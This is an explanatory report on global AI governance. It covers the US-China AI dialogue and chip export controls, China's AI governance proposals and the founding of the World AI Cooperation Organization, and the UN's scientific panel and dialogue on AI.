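# Global AI governance initiatives and the US-China dialogue on AI and chip security

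## Who negotiates, and why AI chips matter

Global AI governance refers to governments' attempts to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence (AI), from declarations of principle to new international organisations. China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, disagree about where these attempts should take place. China wants them in multilateral forums such as the United Nations and bodies it created, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The United States under President Donald Trump rejects global rules for AI, but in September 2026 it agreed to a direct dialogue with Beijing about the technology's risks. Two months later, it tightened its controls on the chips that AI runs on.

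As soon as the White House had announced that dialogue, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called advanced AI "superintelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve that word for a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly everything, but in official American texts from late 2026 it covers AI that already exists.

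### Models, compute and chips

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by starting with random parameters, then repeatedly running the model on text or other data, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the Chinese developers.

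Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on twenty trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip is a processor built to do many thousands of those multiplications at once, where an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's H200 has a rated peak of roughly 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second and reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a single H200 would need about 9,500 years to train the model just described, and 40,000 of them would need a little under three months. The weaker H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market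 to fit under earlier American limits, has a peak of about 150 trillion operations a second in the same number format. To finish in the same time, the job would take six or seven times as many H20s, and more electricity and cabling.

A country's stock of chips limits how large a model its companies can train in a useful time, how many experiments they can run beforehand, and how many customers they can serve once the model is ready. Better training methods can ease these limits by getting more out of the same hardware. Developers can also train for longer, and a country can make its own chips, as China is trying to do. Another option is remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in another country's data centre. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole through which Chinese companies reached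 advanced chips that American firms could not ship to them.

American officials have openly stated the purpose of the limit. They wrote in the export rule of November 2026 that it would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced Super Intelligence (SI) models". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, whose word order differs slightly from the paraphrase here.

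 The exact phrase in the rule is "to train advanced SI models".

### Two meanings of chip security

American and Chinese officials usually mean different chips when they talk about chip security. US officials mean keeping AI chips from users the US government has not authorised, whether those users smuggle the chips or rent access to them. A prominent case in November 2026 was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

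In Beijing, "chip security" mainly concerns chips that China imports, including those that Washington has licensed for sale there. Officials there fear back doors, hidden functions through which the manufacturer, or a government with power over it, could locate a chip, read what it processes or switch it off. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates internet services, data and AI services, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any.

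The US and China can mean different things by "chip security". According to the Associated Press, some US senators want the Department of Commerce to track AI chips so that it notices when they turn up in the wrong country. Tracking makes a chip more secure in the US government's view, but less secure to a Chinese buyer, because it gives a foreign government information about the chip. The two governments could therefore agree to improve chip security and then give their engineers opposite instructions.

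### Who acts for each side

On the American side, President Trump makes the decisions. He met China's president, Xi Jinping, three times between May and November 2026. The White House includes the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy, and Kratsios's science office. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also belongs to the president's executive office. The State Department conducts diplomacy, negotiates treaties and represents the country at the United Nations. The Department of Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export controls. These rules forbid sending a product abroad, or giving access to it, without a government licence. The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, leads the AI talks with China. It also handles public finance and sanctions and chairs the committee that screens foreign investment.

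Congress does not take part in those talks, but it can limit what the negotiators can offer. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by the New York Republican Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If these measures became law, an administration generally could not loosen them by itself, as it can a BIS rule.

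Xi makes the final decisions in Beijing. The Foreign Ministry, under Wang Yi, prepares summits, speaks for China at the United Nations and publishes the official accounts of what leaders agreed. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) negotiates on trade and runs China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, metals that electronics and magnet makers need. Its negotiator is Li Chenggang, who is both international trade representative and vice minister, according to Xinhua's *China, other APEC economies reach nearly 50 practical economic, trade outcomes* (2026). The CAC writes the rules for AI services open to the Chinese public and can summon foreign suppliers, as it did Nvidia. Vice Premier He Lifeng ranks above the ministers and leads the economic talks with the United States, which makes him Bessent's counterpart.

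### What it means that the Treasury leads

When the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and the Foreign Ministry led for China. By September 2026 the subject had moved into trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and Greer met He and Li at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. None of the four negotiators heads a body that tests or regulates AI models.

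The arrangement has an advantage in that Bessent and He already meet, and each has direct access to his president. But AI now shares a channel with tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, so a dispute over any one of these could delay the others. Either side may also be tempted to treat a safety measure as a concession and demand something in return. The agenda is more technical than the Treasury's usual business. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

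Greer said that the September talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Stanciuc notes that Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. The Board of Trade that the two governments agreed to create in May 2026 also appeared to exclude advanced semiconductors and AI and to be meant for "non-sensitive goods", according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

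Yet the Treasury also helps write the chip controls, even though the dialogue Bessent leads leaves them out. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau stated that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce still had to issue the rule, using its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A few days earlier, Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

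### Degrees of binding force

A political statement records what leaders or ministers intend. It creates no legal duty, and a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. Some statements are signed declarations, while others exist only as remarks to journalists, which leave later officials very little to enforce. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke to NBC of "minimum guardrails" and added that the two had not gone into the definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

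A UN General Assembly resolution carries the weight of the states that support it, but it is only a recommendation to them. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI without a vote. The United States had proposed it, and it did not require any country to change its laws. The Assembly has more power within the UN, where it can create bodies and give them budgets. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

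A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. States usually sign first, and the full obligations begin once a state has ratified the treaty and it has entered into force. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, whereas Bessent presented his alert system for AI incidents as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty.

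A leaders' fact sheet is weaker than it looks, because one government writes it for its own public after a meeting and the other does not sign it. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both reported a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, as CBS News noted in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said that both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese ministry called it an "AI Dialogue". The two governments also differed on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by" November and the ministry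 "in" November.

These differences are small, but no joint text settles them. The two governments' accounts differed more after the Beijing summit in May. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the White House listed rare earths among the results, while China's main account did not name them.

National regulations work differently from all of these. The BIS rule of November 2026 took effect the day it was announced, and companies that violate it risk penalties under American law, regardless of what the two presidents have said to each other.

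### Chronology, October 2023 to November 2026

- **18 October 2023:** Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.
- **14 May 2024:** US and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **16 November 2024:** President Joe Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **26 July 2025:** Premier Li Qiang proposes a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai.
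- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.
- **30 October 2025:** Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce in South Korea.
- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump makes a state visit to Beijing.
- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine states sign the founding agreement of WAICO.
- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi visits the United States; the two governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
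- **16 November 2026:** BIS announces new restrictions on remote access to advanced American AI chips.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI safety.

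## China's AI governance proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In less than three years, China moved from proposing principles for AI to hosting a treaty organisation. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In September 2024 China followed it with a plan to train and equip poorer countries, and in July 2025 with the Global AI Governance Action Plan. All three are political statements, but the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty. The first 29 states signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Almost four months later, China's Foreign Ministry was still speaking of getting the organisation into operation.

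### The 2023 principles

Xi presented the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure building and lending abroad. The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China. The text's eleven points set no deadlines, provide no money and assign nobody to check whether states comply.

China asks those who supply AI to other countries to "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other states' internal affairs. Most governments would accept that a foreign company must obey local law, but the difficulty is what that law may require. China's rules of August 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a foreign company that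 followed the principle in China would have to censor its chatbot's answers.

The passage on access gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. China asks developers to share knowledge and release their technology as open source, so that others can download and adapt it. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and barriers that states create through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". American chip controls are the obvious example, though the text does not mention the United States. A country that cannot buy the hardware can do little with a right to develop AI, and a government that accepted this paragraph would find it hard to defend those controls.

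The Initiative proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under such a system, regulators sort AI by the harm it could do and apply the strictest tests to the most dangerous kinds. The European Union's AI Act takes the same approach. China's text does not specify the levels or who would do the testing. It also calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. On military AI, the Initiative calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries.

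Its final point calls for developing countries to have more say in AI governance and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. China founded one of its own almost three years later.

### Capacity building and the 2025 Action Plan

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at UN headquarters in New York in September 2024. Capacity building means training, equipment and funding that help poorer countries develop and use AI. The plan covers digital infrastructure, uses of AI in industry and public services, education, data, and safety. It mostly sets general aims, but China promised to hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

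China released the wider Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Xinhua's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan's thirteen points read more like a programme of work than the 2023 text does. It calls on governments to build clean power supplies, networks and data centres, and to agree on common standards for computing capacity. It also asks them to develop open-source communities across borders, improve the supply of training data and limit AI's use of energy and water. The plan assigns technical standards to existing bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) and the International Organization for Standardization.

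It also asks countries that lead in AI to help the others through joint laboratories, shared datasets and training. One suggestion is a platform for the mutual recognition of safety evaluations, through which countries would accept each other's test results. This would spare smaller states the cost of testing every model themselves, but they would have to trust the country that did.

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
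|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey local law; no interference in other states through AI | One of the plan's guiding principles |
| Access | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Power, networks and data centres, with support for poorer countries |
| Technology barriers | Opposition to monopolies, exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | Reducing and removing barriers through cooperation; free movement of non-sensitive technical resources |
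| Human control | AI should always remain under it | "Controllable" AI as a general aim, with no equivalent sentence |
| Risk levels | Testing based on them | Also testing by level, plus sharing of threat information and emergency response |
| Military AI | Prudence, above all from major countries | No provision |
| International bodies | Discussion of a new institution within the UN | Support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue |

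The later text is more practical and less confrontational. China kept the complaint about barriers but removed the words that pointed to American sanctions. It also limited the free movement of technology to non-sensitive resources, a limit that American export officials could use as easily as Chinese ones.

The Action Plan adds detail about data centres and energy but drops the demand for human control and the appeal for military restraint, which addressed the gravest risks. A domestic safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025 still listed the loss of human control among the dangers of AI. But Chinese officials did not make it central to the plan they offered other governments, many of which were more concerned with getting access to AI.

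### From proposal to signature

On the day the Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join.

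Xi raised the proposal himself at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. In June 2026, when the Chinese government published a white paper on global governance, Xinhua reported that China was "stepping up preparations" for the organisation (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). But according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July.

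The ceremony took place on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference, which drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Most of those delegations did not sign the agreement.

### What the founding agreement provides

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the fullest official summary of WAICO in English. It describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

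Some of the wording comes directly from Chinese diplomacy. The agreement upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a Belt and Road slogan that the 2023 Initiative also uses, and repeats the Initiative's "people-centered" principle. These phrases impose no particular duty, but dozens of governments have now signed a treaty that contains them.

A second summary, from the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, gives a clearer picture of WAICO's intended work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI products from different suppliers work together, and supporting open-source development.

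Technical standards specify, for example, how to label a dataset, measure a model's error rate or pass data between programs. When two countries use the same standards, a company can sell its product in both without redesigning it. The country that writes the first draft of a standard often has an advantage, because its companies already build to it. Open source helps China in a similar way. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone may download, and a ministry or start-up that builds its services on them is likely to keep using Chinese technology. The other members also benefit, because they get capable software without paying for each use.

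Neither summary covers WAICO's organs, voting rules or budget, or how its secretary-general is chosen. The 2025 proposal promised membership to any willing government, and China still invites others to join, but neither summary covers how the organisation admits new members after its founding or whether existing members can refuse them.

These rules would decide how much power China has over WAICO. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, which China founded in 2015 with its headquarters in Beijing, votes largely follow each member's share of the capital. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, and the bank's most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China can block them alone. Smaller partners could outvote China in WAICO if each state has one vote, but not if votes follow contributions or members decide everything by consensus. Under any voting system, a host that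 pays most of the budget and supplies many of the staff has influence over the organisation's daily work.

On 18 November 2026, Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin's government issued a decree accepting the agreement that establishes WAICO (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Russian law requires parliament to ratify any treaty that transfers state powers to an international organisation or makes the decisions of its organs legally binding on Russia. By acting without parliament, the government indicated that it believes WAICO does neither. If that reading is right, WAICO can recommend standards and run projects, but cannot order its members to adopt a rule.

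### Entry into force

After signing, each state must still ratify the agreement or, as Russia did, accept it, which has the same effect in international law. Until then, the state's only duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A treaty usually sets how many states must consent before it enters into force. If it doesn't, all the states that negotiated it must consent by default, which can take years.

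China consented first, when its legislature's Standing Committee voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia followed on 18 November. The Russian decree instructs the Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the state that collects the members' consents and announces when the agreement takes effect.

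Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, told reporters on 9 November that China would work to bring the organisation into operation, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language website (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). He gave no opening date. The wait could be short, since the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, another treaty body that China initiated, opened in October 2025, less than five months after its founding states signed its treaty.

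### The members

According to Stan, the first 29 founders were China, twelve other Asian states, ten African states, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The Chinese ministry and the RCC name seven of the twelve other Asian founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Ethiopia and Cameroon, bringing the number of founders named to 16.

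Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, Guo put the number of founding members at 38, one more than the total from the two rounds of signing, so states that signed after the ceremony could evidently still become founders.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
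|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Caucasus | 13: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10: Cameroon, Ethiopia and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | 3: Belarus, Russia, Serbia | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3: Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

China is the only one of the named members whose companies build models close to the frontier. Russia has capable developers in Sberbank and Yandex, but sanctions and export controls prevent them from legally buying advanced American chips. Brazil and Indonesia have large markets and many engineers, but mostly use models made elsewhere. Kazakhstan has an AI ministry and in 2025 opened a supercomputer that runs on Nvidia's H200 chips. Most of the poorer members have more immediate needs, such as reliable electricity, data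 centres, trained staff and models that work in local languages.

The choice of signatories reflects these interests. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister and Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, as shown in a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Accounts differ on who signed for Russia. China's ministry lists Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. The government-owned Russian newspaper presents the organisation as a way to prevent the digital inequality that an AI race could worsen.

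WAICO promises wider access to AI, which is clearly attractive to Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, all under heavy American trade restrictions. WAICO also includes states that are not at odds with Washington. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies, and Serbia, a candidate for European Union membership, has chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an older group in which most Western governments take part. Joining WAICO does not require a country to leave such groups or stop buying American chips.

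### Those that stayed out

Based on the regional figures, the United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the European Union were not among the first 29, and none of them signed in late July. The Chinese, Russian and press accounts do not name Japan, South Korea or India as founders, but they leave five of the Asian founders unidentified.

In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The White House's AI strategy, published that July, three days before China's Action Plan, called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and exporting complete American packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries. WAICO could help decide which standards those countries use, so the administration has a commercial reason to stay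 away as well as an ideological one.

European governments, by contrast, favour international rules for AI, but they already have some. The EU has its AI Act, and in September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. The presence of Russia and Belarus, both under EU sanctions, is another likely obstacle to their joining WAICO. A headquarters in China would probably not have kept the Europeans out by itself, since Britain, France and Germany were all founding members of the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, although Washington had urged its allies not to join. But the bank offered its members shares, votes in proportion to those shares, and a chance for their companies to win contracts. A wealthy country with its own AI industry has less to gain from WAICO's training and shared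 software.

The absence of these countries limits what WAICO can do. It may set common standards for a large group of AI users, but most frontier AI companies are headquartered in countries that have not joined. China is the exception, and it can already regulate its own developers without a treaty.

### Xi's pledges

Xi made his offer to developing countries on 17 July 2026, when he opened the conference in Shanghai. According to China Economic Review, he promised 5,000 training places in AI over five years. He also promised that China would set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and promote its Mazu warning system in 30 countries. Mazu uses AI to help forecasters warn of storms, floods and other hazards.

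The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. If China divided them evenly among the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, the main alliance of such states at the UN, each would receive seven or eight a year. That could make a difference to a small country with only a handful of AI specialists in government, but it would hardly be noticeable in Indonesia or Ethiopia. The effect also depends heavily on what counts as a place, which could be anything from a two-week seminar to a degree.

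Some of the centres continue earlier projects. China opened an AI centre with the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2024, and in 2025 it promised one to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes Russia and India. In his July speech, Xi included these in a larger programme and added new partners, so not every centre on the list is a result of WAICO. He made the pledges on behalf of China, which could carry them out even if WAICO never opened.

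In November there was still little evidence that the pledges were being met. When Guo spoke about WAICO on the 9th, he described capacity building for poorer countries as future work and gave no figures for places filled or centres opened. Chen Zhimin, vice president of Fudan University in Shanghai, announced in July on CGTN's *World AI Conference* that the university had started its own programme for visiting scholars from those countries, but he did not present it as part of the 5,000 places. The weather system will be the easiest of the three pledges to check, because that only requires finding out whether each country's forecasters are using it.

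### A rival to the United Nations?

According to China Economic Review's summary, the Chinese business magazine Caixin described WAICO as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Legally, WAICO is outside that system. The agreement requires it to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but this does not make it part of the UN or answerable to the General Assembly. To become a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, it would have to negotiate an agreement with the UN and have the Assembly approve it.

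WAICO could take attention and money away from the UN's AI bodies, which are open to all 193 member states. A small foreign ministry may have only one official covering AI, who cannot attend every meeting. States could also take a proposal to whichever forum is more likely to approve it. Standards are a particular risk because the 2025 Action Plan left them to established international bodies, but harmonising them is now one of WAICO's main functions.

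UN Secretary-General António Guterres treated the new organisation as an addition to the UN's work. He attended the signing and told the conference the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His attendance was valuable to China because it suggested that he did not consider WAICO a threat to the UN.

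His words only partly support China's case. The 2023 Initiative proposed an international institution that states would discuss within the UN. WAICO is an international institution, but it did not come out of UN discussions. The principle that every nation needs a seat also favours the UN over WAICO, to which about a fifth of UN members belong. China replies that membership is open and that the UN remains the main channel. Whether the two bodies compete will depend on practical matters, such as whether WAICO adopts existing UN standards or writes its own, and whether it shares its training programmes with UN agencies.

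### Whose organisation is it?

China proposed WAICO, hosts it, and was the first to ratify the agreement. It is also by far the strongest AI power among the named members. Critics can fairly doubt that Laos or Togo will outvote a country that supplies the models, the training and perhaps most of the budget. Xi openly called the founding of WAICO a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

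Supporters answer that these countries have even less influence elsewhere. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argued that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. Xinhua reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Statements from a state newspaper and a guest of honour are weak evidence of how the organisation will treat its members. But the underlying complaint is sound, because small groups of rich countries produced many of the earlier international agreements on AI, and governments with no AI industry had little chance to influence them.

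Members can benefit from the organization even if China leads it. A country may accept Beijing's influence over technical standards in return for training for its civil servants and software it can adapt to its own languages. The bargain becomes worse if switching suppliers later proves too expensive. Open-source models reduce that risk, because a government can keep running a downloaded copy even if relations with China worsen. Data centres, cloud services and maintenance contracts are harder to replace.

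### How much is there about safety?

WAICO's purposes include safety alongside benefit and fairness, and the RCC's summary refers to "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. But the list of main functions includes no safety functions, such as testing frontier models, reporting accidents or inspecting developers. The technical and ethical guidelines that Ma promised in 2025 could fill some of these gaps, as could harmonised standards if they included common methods for testing whether a model helps people make weapons or resists attempts to shut it down.

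At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, backed an international consortium to deal with emerging risks from AI, Outlook Business reported. Such a group would need access to the most capable models and to the researchers who build them. WAICO could provide a meeting place, but so far its membership would bring in only the Chinese developers of those models.

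China holds that development and safety belong together. According to the China Economic Review, Xi told the 2026 conference that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". A country without engineers or testing laboratories cannot check the AI it imports, so training programmes may improve safety even when their main purpose is economic. They would help most with fraud, faulty medical software and other harms that local officials can detect. Preventing a developer in California or Hangzhou from losing control of a frontier model is a different task, and the published summaries describe no WAICO powers for it.

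## AI governance at the United Nations

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together for talks. Every UN member can attend the Dialogue, while WAICO had 38 founding members in November 2026.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. China has supported both from the start. The United States let the resolution pass but spoke out against UN governance of AI a month later, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members.

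### From resolution to report

One state or a small group of states usually drafts a General Assembly resolution and negotiates the text with the others. The Assembly then adopts it by vote or by consensus, which means only that no member asked for a vote. A resolution that creates a body also sets its size, its tasks and who receives its reports. Member states can ignore those reports, debate them or base a further resolution on them.

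The two AI bodies go back to an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives, and only seven, all developed, took part in all of them. In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

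Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, which sets out how the two bodies work. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States was willing to vote alone that day but did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution.

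### The two resolutions of 2024

The Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one drafted by the United States under President Biden and one by China.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* | 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* |
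| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Main requests | Test AI for risks before release; let users and outsiders report flaws and misuse; develop labels for AI-generated content; protect human rights | Train people in developing countries; share knowledge; research jointly; transfer technology on terms both sides accept |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

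The strongest sentence in the American text calls on governments to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law. The State Department briefed diplomats from 90 countries days before the Assembly adopted the text, according to CDT, an American digital rights group whose chief executive spoke at the event. The Chinese text is mainly about access. Its most pointed passage calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which matches China's complaint about American chip controls.

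The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution, as the White House noted after Biden and Xi met in Lima that November. Both texts had something to offer the other side, since the American one includes help for developing countries and the Chinese one uses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Both also left out military AI, the subject on which the two governments were least likely to agree.

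Their support committed them to very little. The United States could endorse a non-discriminatory business environment and keep the chip controls it had tightened nine months earlier, because the resolution did not require it to lift them. China could endorse the passages on human rights and still require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The two votes show that both governments wanted to appear cooperative in 2024 and could agree on general principles, but they are poor evidence that either would have accepted a limit on its own conduct.

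In September 2024, China and Zambia hosted a meeting in New York on implementing China's resolution. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two countries now lead a Group of Friends, the UN's term for an informal coalition, on AI capacity building. China can use the group to present its positions to the UN in the name of many states.

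The American resolution of March 2024 also had consequences the Trump administration did not want. In Geneva in July 2026, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, described it as the start of the UN's emerging system for governing AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

### The scientific panel

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Candidates applied through an open call, Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed the list as a whole. Resolution 79/325 allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN staff.

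The members review existing research and do not test AI models themselves. They publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it may describe what a policy would do but may not tell governments to adopt it. They can also issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel has no power to demand data from companies, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

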